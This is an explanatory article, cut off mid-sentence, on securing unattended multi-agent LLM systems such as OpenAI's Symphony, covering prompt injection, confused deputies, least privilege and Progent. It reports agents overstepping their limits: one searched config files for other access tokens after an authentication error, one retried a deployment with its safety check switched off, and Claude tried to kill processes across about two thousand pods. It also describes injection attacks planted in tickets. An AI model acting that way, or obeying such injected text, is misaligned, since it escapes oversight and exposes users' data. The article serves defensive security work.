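# Security of unattended multi-agent LLM systems with tool access

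## What unattended multi-agent systems are and what threatens them

An unattended multi-agent LLM system is software that gives each task on a list to an AI agent, which works on it with real tools, sometimes for hours, while no person watches. A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. By itself it only produces text, but it becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop, in which the model proposes an action, receives the result and proposes the next one until it stops. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

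People still write the tasks for such a system and usually look at the results. The self-driving company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight and has finished code changes to review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The security problem arises in between, when a program whose next step nobody can fully predict has working access to company systems.

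### One ticket from filing to result

Suppose a software company has ten agents that handle its ticket queue. They can use a code repository, a shell (which runs typed commands on a computer), the customer database and email. One evening, a finance employee files a ticket asking for a fix to the nightly invoice job, which keeps failing.

The issue tracker that holds the ticket also serves as the task queue, the list of pending work. An orchestrator, which may be a plain program or itself an agent, reads the queue, assigns the ticket to a free worker and tracks whether that worker finishes, crashes or needs to be stopped. A worker is an agent with one assigned task, and each attempt at the task is a run.

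Between the worker's model and the company's systems stands the harness, the ordinary software that calls the model, carries out its requests and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On the invoice ticket it would go like this:

1. The harness builds a prompt. It contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do and where it is working, and finally the ticket. Each message carries a role that tells the model how much weight to give it; in falling order the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.
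2. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, a structured request to run an operation. Here it asks for a shell command that prints the invoice job's error log.
3. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer prompt.
4. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message with no further tool call.

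The worker might find that customer records without a postcode make the job fail. It might then count those records in the database, change the code, run the tests, submit the change for review and email finance. The ticket moves to a status such as "Human Review", and the worker can take another ticket.

The model never accesses the database directly. It emits text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, so any control that must work regardless of what the model writes has to sit in the harness or beyond it. These controls can also cover less than they appear to. Codex has a sandbox, a restricted environment that separates an agent's code from other systems, but Bolin notes that it covers only the shell tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that the operator attaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, must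 enforce their own limits. If the company connects its database and email through MCP, the sandbox does not restrict them.

The prompt also matters for security because log lines, customer records and web pages enter it alongside the operator's instructions. As the prompt grows and nears the model's context limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so late in a long run the worker is acting partly on a summary of what it read earlier.

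### What a watching person would have supplied

OpenAI engineers who steered agents by hand could comfortably manage three to five sessions each. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) explain in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* that they built the orchestrator Symphony to get past that limit, but that once they assigned agents whole tickets, they could no longer nudge an agent mid-task, and sometimes the result was completely wrong. If the invoice worker misreads the ticket and starts rewriting the tax calculation, a person at the screen would correct it within minutes. With nobody there, the worker continues from the misreading all night. It can't usefully ask a question either, because under the Symphony specification a run fails immediately if the agent requests user input.

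A watching person can also refuse a bad action, though how often people do so depends on what they have to judge. Anthropic put 1,053 paid testers through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement for such prompts, so the overall rate may understate what a careful engineer would catch on a live system. Those caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily. People also rarely refuse single actions in ordinary use. Users approve 97% of those prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, though some of those rejections surely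 concern taste rather than danger. Even so, dropping approval of single actions probably removes less protection than it seems to, and less than letting nobody read the plan.

Finally, an unattended system loses the early warning that a person watching it could give. An attacker usually needs several tries, and failed tool calls can reveal the first ones, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's guidance for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An engineer might notice that the invoice worker keeps trying to open the payroll tables. When no one is watching, only software can flag those attempts, and only if someone has set it up to do so. There may also be little time to respond. In one long session at Anthropic, the company's Claude model tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster)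 before an automated check stopped the command.

### Four sources of harm

Researchers have studied hostile text from outside more than any other threat. For example, finance pastes a customer's complaint into the invoice ticket, a line in the complaint tells the reader to email the customer table to an outside address, and the worker sends the table.

A compromised component is a part of the system that an attacker already controls. For example, a library that the worker installs to create PDF invoices might send the worker's database password to an attacker. Pirch and colleagues study OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users extend with third-party add-ons called skills. They cite a February 2026 finding by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that hundreds of these skills were malicious. The compromised component could also be a tool server, another worker, or the model itself if someone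 tampered with its training.

An agent may also pursue its task by means nobody authorized. For example, if the database rejects the worker's login, the worker might search the configuration files, find an administrator's password and use it to finish the repair. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a very similar case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which an agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another case, a deployment failed its safety check and the agent retried with the check switched off. No attacker was involved in either case; the agent understood the goal but went further in pursuing it than the user would have allowed.

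Ordinary mistakes and crashes can cause harm even when no agent misjudges what it is permitted to do. The worker might mistake the live database for a test copy and bill every customer twice, or its process might crash halfway through a batch of emails and the next run might send the first half again. Anthropic describes the typical mistake as misunderstanding the blast radius, which is the most damage a component could do with its authority.

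NIST, the US standards agency, makes similar distinctions in a Federal Register notice (2026). It separates threats into attacks through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security. It leaves aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication. The company with the invoice ticket has to deal with those flaws too, because a duplicate charge costs its customers the same whatever caused it.

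It is useful to keep the sources apart because they need different remedies. A filter that catches hostile instructions won't stop a worker that picks up an administrator's password on its own initiative. A model that resisted every attack and never exceeded its instructions would still leave work half-finished when its machine failed.

### Prompt injection, confused deputies and least privilege

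Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text somewhere the agent will read it, as in the customer's complaint.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a real fix. Parameterised queries specify in advance which part is the command, so the database engine cannot interpret a visitor's input as one. A language model has no such separation. It receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, the fragments of text it processes, and predicts the next token. Training models to favour instructions over data, or marking which passages are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. These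 methods make attacks harder, but David C expects that a complete fix may never come, and would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, and describes a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's example is a compiler, a program that translates users' code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records. According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, the user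 and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A user who wants output in a particular file must hand over a capability for that file, and a user with no right to the billing records has none to hand over. Like the compiler, the invoice worker holds the company's credentials while reading a customer's words. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right authority to each. But nobody can reliably trace a model's tool call to the sentence in the prompt that caused it.

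David C therefore mainly recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and advises against using an LLM at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. He also takes a simple rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would end the invoice worker's access to the customer database as soon as the worker read the complaint, which might make the repair impossible.

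The older and more general form of this advice is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder proposed in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005). The principle was mainly meant to limit the damage from accident or error, so it applies to all four sources of harm, including injection. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, builds on the same idea: an agent without a channel to the outside cannot send documents there, whatever an attacker puts in its prompt.

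The principle is hard to apply to agents, however. To grant only the permissions "necessary to complete the job," someone must know in advance what the job will take, but an agent chooses its tool calls as it works. Permissions that are each justified can also be dangerous together. The invoice worker has good reason to read customer records and to send email, but with both permissions it can leak the database. Muruaga argues that checking each action separately will always miss this, because no single step breaks a rule.

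### What to protect and what to trust

The assets on Muruaga's list translate easily to the invoice ticket:

- company data, here the customer records
- the tools and the operations they offer, such as changing code
- cloud resources
- outside communication channels, here email, through which data can leave
- actions with irreversible effects, such as charging a customer or deleting an account
- the audit trail, without which nobody can establish afterwards what happened

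To protect these, Muruaga trusts the identity provider, which establishes who or what is making a request; the policy services that decide on each request and enforce the decision, along with their signed configuration; the approval service; and an append-only audit store. Everything an attacker could influence is untrusted: model output, retrieved content, documents from users, tool results, messages from other agents and natural-language instructions from any source. The system may use all of that as information, but none of it can grant permission. If another worker reports that finance has approved a refund, the approval service still has to check that claim.

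The worker's own model is also on the untrusted side, so a line in the prompt such as "always ask before deleting" is not an approval gate. An approval gate is a point where software makes an action wait until a person or a reviewing program allows it. Pirch and colleagues draw the same division by comparing agents with operating systems. In their comparison, the model is like a user whose actions need checking, and the runtime (their word for the harness) is like the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to resources.

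Trust in the enforcing components is an assumption that deployed systems often don't justify. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents of the OpenClaw type, one of them designed with security as a main goal. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. Muruaga's analysis also assumes that an attacker takes over one participant at a time. This assumption is weaker for ten workers that run the same model and read the same queue, because a text that misleads one may well mislead the rest.

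### Five boundaries

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on attacks and defences and groups it by which of five boundaries between parts of a system fails first.

| Boundary | What should hold | A failure on the invoice ticket |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent | The requester's text stays a request, below the operator's rules | The ticket tells the worker to ignore the rule against editing live data, and it does |
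| Agent-tool | Tool descriptions and outputs inform the agent without directing it | A tampered database tool returns a command along with the records, and the worker follows it |
| Agent-execution | Something can check or block a proposed action before it takes effect | The harness runs a script from the model that reads stored passwords |
| Agent-agent | A message from another agent is a contribution, with no authority of its own | A second worker writes that a deletion has approval, and the first deletes |
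| System-environment | Web pages, emails and documents remain observations | A customer's email steers the worker |

In their formal version, each interface *i* has a contract Γ*ᵢ* = (*Tᵢ*, *Aᵢ*, *Cᵢ*, *Sᵢ*), which sets the trust, authority, capability and state that may pass through it. A transfer counts as a violation only if it exceeds the contract. In a chain of transfers, the incident's primary boundary is the earliest one violated, and everything after that is propagation. If a customer's email leads the worker to query the database, enlist a second worker and send the records out, the primary boundary is the one between the system and its environment, although the damage happened at the email tool. The rule identifies where an incident began, which need not be the best place to stop the next one. If David C is right that models will go on confusing data with instructions, much of the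 protection has to come from later boundaries. The scheme fits crashes poorly, since a process can crash without exceeding any contract.

A ticket queue also makes it harder to tell where text came from. The customer's words come from outside, but once finance pastes them into the ticket, the harness presents them to the worker as part of the user's request. Delegation, the passing of a task and some authority from one agent to another, has a similar effect. Anthropic found that an orchestrating agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the agent that receives it, so any delegated task looks fully authorised. Its engineers therefore check the task when it is handed over, while it is still recognisable as an agent's choice.

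Jing and colleagues report that research has covered the five unevenly. Attacks at the user-agent and system-environment boundaries have fairly mature benchmarks. Work on checking actions before execution, isolating agents from one another and recovering from corrupted memory is less systematic. A company that leaves ten workers running overnight depends heavily on all three defenses.

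## Dispatching tasks from a queue to worker agents

Symphony, OpenAI's orchestrator, assigns tickets from a company's issue tracker to coding agents. OpenAI published it mainly as a specification, a document of rules and default settings from which others can build the program, with a sample implementation in Elixir. The specification supports one tracker, Linear, and assumes the agent is Codex.

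Kotliarskyi and colleagues were working in a code repository where Codex had to write every line. Each engineer could manage three to five sessions. Beyond that, people forgot which session was doing what and jumped between terminals to revive stalled tasks. The team first had a Codex session poll Linear and start sub-agents for new tickets. This worked but wasn't very reliable, and in the published design an ordinary program does that job.

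On some OpenAI teams, the number of landed pull requests (proposed code changes that reach the main branch) rose by 500% in the first three weeks. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't give the starting number, say how many teams saw such a rise, or compare them with teams that worked the old way. Engineers also began filing speculative tickets once a ticket took almost no effort, and a single ticket can produce several pull requests. The count doesn't account for defects, later reversals or reviewers' hours. The rise is partly a reason for caution about leaving such a system alone overnight, because if the same people review the results, they now have far more to read.

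### From open ticket to running worker

Every 30 seconds, Symphony's orchestrator runs a cycle called a tick, in which it checks on running workers and then looks for new work.

The orchestrator queries Linear for the tickets in one project that have an active status, by default "Todo" or "In Progress". A ticket is eligible if it has an ID, a title and a status, no worker already holds it, and a slot is free. A "Todo" ticket must also have no unfinished blockers, which are tickets that have to be finished first. "Cancelled" counts as finished, so cancelling a ticket releases the ones that depend on it, even though the work they need was never done. The blocker rule applies only to "Todo" tickets, so moving a blocked ticket to "In Progress" makes it eligible. The orchestrator takes eligible tickets by priority, then by age.

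When the orchestrator assigns a ticket, it adds it to a set of claimed tickets that no other component can change. Workers never choose their own tasks, so they can't race each other for one. But the set exists only in the orchestrator's memory. After a restart, the orchestrator works out what to do from Linear and the files on disk, and a second orchestrator pointed at the same project would have no access to the first one's claims. One remedy is a lock that is visible in the tracker itself, which the GitHub user logicalicy lists in *Symphony* among the additions to a modified version.

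Each ticket gets a workspace, a directory named after the ticket's identifier. The orchestrator replaces unusual characters in the name and checks that the directory is inside a configured root and that the agent will start in that directory. These precautions keep an oddly named ticket from launching an agent elsewhere on the disk. They don't stop a running agent's commands from reading files outside the directory; the sandbox has to do that. Symphony keeps the workspace after a successful run and reuses it if the ticket comes back. A later worker can pick up where an earlier one stopped, but it also inherits anything harmful the earlier one left behind.

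The prompt comes from `WORKFLOW.md` in the team's code repository. The top of the file holds settings, and the rest is a template with placeholders for the ticket's title, description, labels and other fields. If the template refers to a field that doesn't exist, the run fails rather than starting with incomplete instructions. The template also receives the attempt number, so a team can write different instructions for retries.

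The orchestrator then starts Codex in the workspace and passes it the prompt, an approval policy and sandbox settings. A turn ends when the model stops calling tools and may last up to an hour. After each turn, the worker checks the ticket and, if it is still active, starts another turn in the same conversation with only a short instruction to continue. A worker can run up to 20 turns, so by default one run can last twenty hours. Symphony's developer explains in frantic.im's *Building Symphony* that the limit prevents the accumulated conversation from keeping the model stuck indefinitely without making progress. Work on the ticket can continue after the limit is reached, because the orchestrator checks the ticket again one second after any normal exit and starts a new worker if the ticket is still active.

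### Stalls, retries and handover

If Codex sends no event for five minutes, the orchestrator treats the worker as stalled, kills it, and schedules a retry. This catches a hung worker but not one doing the wrong thing, because a worker that repeats a useless command all night keeps producing events.

After a failure, the orchestrator waits before trying again, and the wait doubles each time up to a ceiling. This is exponential backoff, and for attempt *n* the delay in seconds is

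delay = min(10 × 2^(*n* − 1), 300)

which gives 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and five minutes from then on. The delay has a ceiling but the number of retries does not. If a ticket's run fails immediately every time, the orchestrator will try it about a hundred times in an eight-hour night.

Reconciliation, the check at the start of each tick, compares the running workers with their tickets in Linear. If a ticket has reached a terminal status such as "Done", the orchestrator stops the worker and deletes the workspace. If the ticket has moved to a status that is neither active nor terminal, the orchestrator stops the worker but keeps the files. A person can therefore stop a run at the next tick by changing the ticket's status in Linear. If Linear doesn't respond, the orchestrator leaves all workers running and tries again later, so this way of stopping them doesn't work during an outage.

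A successful run usually ends with the ticket in "Human Review", which is neither an active nor a terminal status. The worker sets this status because the orchestrator only reads from the tracker. The reviewer gets the proposed change with evidence that it works, which at OpenAI can include a video of the new feature running in the product. If the agent has gone badly wrong, Symphony's developer rewrites the ticket and moves it to "Rework". Codex then has workflow instructions to start from scratch and avoid the old approach. If the change is accepted, the ticket moves to "Merging", where an agent resolves conflicts, reruns unreliable checks and merges the change into the main branch.

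| Setting | Default in the specification |
|---|---|
| Time between ticks | 30 seconds |
| Workers running at once | 10 |
| Turns in one run | 20 |
| Longest turn | 1 hour |
| Silence that counts as a stall | 5 minutes |
| Longest wait before a retry | 5 minutes |
| Number of retries | No limit |
| Time limit for setup and cleanup scripts | 60 seconds |
| Approval policy and sandbox | Left to the implementer |

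### Fourteen tickets and ten slots

Suppose the company with the invoice ticket runs Symphony with these defaults. At 22:00:00, three workers are running and a tick begins.

1. The orchestrator reconciles. The invoice worker last sent an event at 21:54:45, more than five minutes ago, because a database query has hung. The orchestrator kills that worker and schedules a retry for ten seconds later. An employee has cancelled the second worker's ticket, so the orchestrator stops that worker and deletes its workspace. The third ticket is still "In Progress" and its worker carries on. Nine of the ten slots are now free.
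2. It validates its configuration, checking for instance that it can read the workflow file and that it has a key for Linear. If this failed, it would start nothing new in this tick, but the checks in the first step would already have happened.
3. It fetches 17 active tickets. One has a running worker, the invoice ticket has a claim because of its pending retry, and one "Todo" ticket has an unfinished blocker. The other 14 are eligible.
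4. It sorts them. Three have priority 1, four have priority 2, five have priority 3 and two have no priority, which puts them last.
5. It dispatches the first nine, which are all seven tickets with priority 1 or 2 and the two oldest with priority 3. Five tickets wait.

At 22:00:10 the retry timer for the invoice ticket goes off. All ten slots are full, so the orchestrator sets a new timer. The specification's reference algorithm counts this as another attempt, so the wait grows to 20 seconds, then 40, although nothing has failed again. The ticket is still claimed, so the regular ticks skip it. When a slot opens, one of the five waiting tickets will probably take it at the next tick, even if finance marked the invoice job as the most urgent.

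When the invoice ticket gets a slot, the new worker finds the old worker's files. But killing the old process did not undo anything it had done elsewhere, so finance may get a second email.

### Tickets that agents write

Agents can write tickets too. At OpenAI, an engineer may file a ticket that asks an agent to study the code and propose a plan. Once the engineer is happy with the plan, the agent breaks it into a tree of tickets and records which ones block which. The blocker rule then determines the order of the work. When Kotliarskyi and colleagues marked an upgrade of React, a library for building web interfaces, as blocked by a move to the build tool Vite, agents began the upgrade only after the move was complete. frantic.im describes another migration with more than 20 tickets in three phases, each of which unblocked the next.

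Agents also file tickets themselves. A worker that notices a slow function or a better design outside its task opens a new ticket for people to evaluate and schedule later, and agents go on to carry out many of these. The team evaluates these tickets by habit, but the specification doesn't enforce it. A ticket's project and status determine whether it is eligible for dispatch, and the agent that files the ticket picks the status. A ticket filed under "Backlog", which isn't active by default, waits for a person to move it, while a worker can pick up one filed under "Todo" within 30 seconds.

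Symphony's developer once let an agent file tickets without any check, as a stress test. A ticket called "Manage This Project" told the agent to look at the board periodically and file feature requests in an endless loop. The project was a small to-do app without the tests and setup that help agents work. The orchestrator handled the load well, but the agents kept breaking each other's work, got stuck resolving conflicts and struggled to get a working development environment. This did little harm in a test. On a company's real queue, the limit of ten workers would slow such a loop but not end it.

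### Who picks the next task

In Symphony, whoever files tickets decides the tasks, and a program with fixed rules decides their order. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic that had no orchestrator. Sixteen agents shared one repository in Git, a system that tracks and merges changes to code. Each agent chose what looked like the next most obvious problem and claimed it by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose again. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel.

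Claiming tasks worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But building the kernel was a single large task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got the agents making progress again with a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' own compiler. Each agent then looked for bugs in different files.

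Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also started with equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file. According to Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, agents held their locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Some changed the file without taking the lock. Cursor then dropped the locks and made an agent's write fail if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents made small, safe changes and none of them took on the hard problems.

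Dividing roles among agents worked for Cursor. Planner agents explore the code and create tasks, workers complete them without coordinating with one another, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. With this arrangement, hundreds of workers wrote over a million lines of a web browser in close to a week. In a later post about the project, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin adds that the system became stable enough to run continuously for a week and made the vast majority of the commits (saved changes) to the browser. However, The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that in a later version, planners that knew about each other blocked one another with competing edits, and that Cursor had a neutral agent settle the merge conflicts.

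The agent teams feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mixes these approaches. A lead session starts the other agents, and a shared task list records dependencies, according to Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms*. The agents take tasks from the list themselves as they finish earlier ones, and they can also message each other directly. File locks keep two agents from claiming the same task, according to *Claude Code Agent Teams*, a guide from the vendor Morph.

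| Design | Who decides what comes next | What keeps two workers off one task |
|---|---|---|
| Symphony | People and agents file tickets; a program orders them by priority and age | Claims that only the orchestrator can change |
| Carlini's compiler | Each agent, for itself | Files in a shared Git folder |
| Cursor's early versions (Lin) | Each agent, for itself | Locks, then writes that fail if the shared file has changed |
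| Cursor's planners and workers (Lin) | Planner agents, with a judge that ends or renews each cycle | The planners' division of the work |
| Claude Code agent teams (Osmani) | The lead session, then each agent from a shared list | File locks on claims |

All of these mechanisms are better at preventing two workers from taking the same ticket than at preventing them from doing the same work. Work on the to-do app became chaotic even though Symphony's claims functioned correctly, and Carlini's agents stalled on the kernel even though every lock worked. How well the work divides into independent pieces seems to matter more than the claiming mechanism.

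For security, these designs differ mainly in who could abuse the coordination. When agents manage the locks, the scheme works only if they follow the rules, and Cursor's agents broke them with no attacker involved. An attacker who controlled one agent could claim every task or delete the other agents' claims. In a design with planners, an attacker who misled one planner could direct many workers. A Symphony worker can't change the orchestrator's claims, but if it can write to the tracker, it can do much of the same damage there.

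### Write access to the queue is authority

Anyone who can put a ticket into an active status in the right project can direct a worker. At OpenAI, a product manager and a designer file feature requests without checking out the code, and one engineer made three significant changes from the Linear app on a phone. Someone who gets into a designer's Linear account can therefore use an agent with access to the repository. The worker acts with its own credentials rather than the rights of the person who filed the ticket, which makes it another example of Hardy's confused deputy. Symphony's orchestrator can't distinguish between requesters, because its ticket record has fields for title, description, priority, status, labels, blockers and dates, but none for who wrote or last changed the ticket.

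Editing a ticket is nearly as powerful as filing one:

- A new description goes into the prompt of the next run, so text that a manager read and approved on Monday may not be the text that a worker gets on Tuesday.
- A higher priority moves a ticket up the queue, and ten long-running urgent tickets can occupy every slot.
- A false blocker holds a "Todo" ticket back indefinitely.
- Changing the status to "Done" kills the worker and deletes its workspace, including any work that it hasn't saved elsewhere.

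Permission to comment on tickets can also matter for security. In the GitHub user markoinla's version of *Symphony Elixir*, the orchestrator collects new comments on a ticket between turns and adds them to the worker's next prompt. This gives engineers back some of the ability to steer the worker that they lost when they stopped watching sessions, but it gives the same ability to everyone who can comment.

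The workers also write to the queue. Kotliarskyi and colleagues didn't want to expose the Linear access token to them, so the harness keeps the token and offers a tool that sends Linear any request the model composes. The worker can't steal the token, but it can do whatever the token allows. If the token covers the whole company's Linear workspace, the invoice worker could rewrite another team's tickets and so give orders to that team's agents. The specification's hardening guidance suggests limiting the tool to the intended project. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, maintains a version of *Symphony* that goes further and limits a worker's updates to the ticket it is working on.

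This access also weakens human review. InfoQ's news report *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes Symphony as a system in which a person reviews the output of each finished task, and OpenAI uses it that way. In the specification, however, "Human Review" is only a ticket status, and the worker that should wait there may have a tool that can move the ticket to "Merging". Unless the code host separately blocks merges that lack a person's approval, the review depends on the agent following its prompt.

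The workflow file deserves at least as much protection as the queue, because it contains the agent's prompt and sets its approval policy, its sandbox and the number of workers. It can also contain hooks, which are shell scripts that the orchestrator runs when it creates a workspace or starts a run. The specification treats these hooks as fully trusted. The orchestrator rereads the file whenever it changes and applies the new version to later runs without a restart. Workers that are already running may keep the old settings, so some may stay in a looser sandbox for hours after an operator tightens it.

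An agent that edits `WORKFLOW.md` in its own workspace changes only a copy. But if that edit passes review among dozens of other edits and reaches the copy that the orchestrator reads, it changes the rules for all later agents. Automattic moves the operator's settings, such as the choice of agent and the source of tickets, into a separate file. The prompt and hooks stay in `WORKFLOW.md`, so changes to it still need careful review.

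### When a retry overrides a refusal

Retries make sense for crashes, but Symphony also retries when an agent has stopped for a good reason. Suppose the invoice worker decides that a ticket asks for something improper, explains this in its final message and leaves the ticket "In Progress". The turn has ended normally and the ticket is still active, so the worker's next prompt is an instruction to continue. This can repeat until the twentieth turn, after which a new worker gets the full task again.

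Dispatching a ticket again after a worker refuses it can defeat a safeguard that works most of the time. If a model declined a harmful task in 95% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of twenty went ahead would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a new worker may find its predecessor's notes in the workspace, which could make it either more careful or more inclined to finish the task. Still, a refusal is final only if something moves the ticket out of the active statuses, and the specification leaves that to the agent and its prompt.

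logicalicy adds limits on continuations, on retries after failures and on the money spent on each ticket, and saves the running totals so that a restart doesn't reset them. That version also has an emergency halt that software can't clear. All of these would stop an endless loop, although a limit on retries doesn't distinguish a refusal from a crash either.

### What the specification leaves open

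OpenAI deliberately leaves the approval policy and sandbox to implementers, who must document their choices. These can be very permissive. The specification's example for a trusted environment approves all commands and file changes automatically. OpenAI's sample workflow, quoted in Lossless Group's *Symphony*, sets the approval policy to "never" and the sandbox to "workspace-write", and its prompt tells the agent that the session is unattended and never to ask a person for follow-up. If an operator omits the approval and sandbox settings, the Elixir version that markoinla documents rejects requests for extra permission and limits writing to the ticket's workspace.

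Two systems can therefore both follow the specification even if one confines its workers tightly and the other lets them run anything. A buyer who knows that a product implements Symphony knows how it schedules work but very little about what a worker can damage. OpenAI warns that Symphony is a preview for trusted environments and that the Elixir program is a prototype for evaluation only, and it recommends that users build their own hardened version. According to the hardening guidance, a permissive setup can lead to data leaks or the compromise of a whole machine, and implementers shouldn't trust ticket text just because it arrived through the normal workflow.

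As part of that hardening, Automattic's version lets operators pause the queue or stop a single ticket, and these orders survive a restart. A second agent with read-only access can review a worker's changes before they leave the workspace. Automattic still describes its version as an engineering preview for trusted environments. In an optional quality gate, a model scores each ticket for clarity before dispatch and holds back the unclear ones. This should prevent many wasted runs, but a clearly written malicious request, such as one to email the customer table to an outside address, can still pass. To stop such requests, the operator has to restrict both who can make a ticket eligible, for instance with a label that only a few people can apply, and what the worker can do once it has the ticket.

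## Setting what each worker is permitted to do

Before a worker starts on a ticket, the operator has to decide which tools it gets, which resources and operations each tool covers, whose identity it acts under, how long its credentials last and what it may pass to a sub-agent. The invoice worker needs the code repository, the job's error log, part of the customer table and a way to tell finance that the job is working again. It doesn't need to open the payroll tables, delete customer records or email strangers, but an ordinary login to the company's database and mail system might allow all of this.

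### Tools and their arguments

The crudest limit is to leave a tool out. This works for tools the worker never needs, but not for email, which the invoice worker uses to reach finance and an attacker would use to reach an outside address. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared its own system with other defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents under attack. One of these defenses had a model choose the tools for each task in advance and removed the rest. Agents using it completed fewer tasks and let more attacks through than agents using Progent, which also checks the arguments of each call.

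A list of tools can also go out of date. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) identifies plugins, tool servers and sub-agents as threats to an agent's runtime when they give the agent abilities the user didn't expect.

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments. For the invoice ticket it might contain these:

- Allow the database tool to read the customer table.
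- Allow the email tool when the recipient is the finance department.
- Forbid the database tool to write to live billing data.

Progent gives forbid rules precedence over allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither, so an email to an outside address would fail. An ordinary program checks each call against the rules, so no wording in the worker's prompt can change the result.

Someone has to write such rules for every ticket, and for some tasks nobody can write them in advance. If the task is "do what Alice's email asks", the necessary permissions depend on an email that the agent hasn't opened yet. Progent has an LLM write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the run goes on. That LLM reads tool results, which may contain an attacker's text, so a second program examines each proposal. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy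 *P′* is a narrowing when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and it takes effect at once. Anything else is an expansion and needs approval. The program that decides is an SMT solver, which works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. Here it looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. On AgentDojo, 6% of the updates were expansions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because hostile tool results might lead it to loosen its own rules, and because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The solver, added in a May 2026 revision, addresses the first problem. The second remains because a policy that starts too broad can stay too broad without ever expanding.

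On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. In these runs the approver accepted every expansion, as a careless user might, so the low rates reflect the LLM's choice of rules, not the solver's guarantee. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

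An unattended system can have Progent refuse every expansion automatically. This setting let through the fewest attacks of those that work without a person, but a worker can't finish a task like Alice's, which turns out partway through to require another tool.

Progent also fits a ticket queue less well because Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign, but a ticket may contain a pasted customer complaint. If the LLM reads that complaint as part of the request, it may allow the outside address in the first policy, and later messages to that address would not count as expanding the policy. The operator can prevent this by forbidding outside recipients in Progent's generic policy, a fixed set of rules that takes precedence over the policy for the task.

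The other difficulty is deciding what happens after a tool call is refused. Progent's default response is to suggest that the agent try other tools or arguments and continue. That helps an agent that has made a mistake, but it also encourages the kind of search for other access tokens that Anthropic recorded in its incident log. A rule can end the run instead, which seems safer when nobody is watching.

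Operators can install Progent as a proxy in front of an agent's MCP servers without changing the agent. As a proxy, it can't check tools built into the agent, such as a shell. The Codex sandbox restricts shell commands but not calls to MCP servers.

### Whose credential the worker holds

A policy in the harness governs only the calls that pass through the harness. The credential determines what a service will accept from anyone who holds it, including a thief or a script the worker has written. Many services use OAuth, a standard under which a program receives an access token, so it never needs the user's password. The token is usually valid for a limited time and a stated scope.

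Suppose the company could run the invoice worker under any of three identities:

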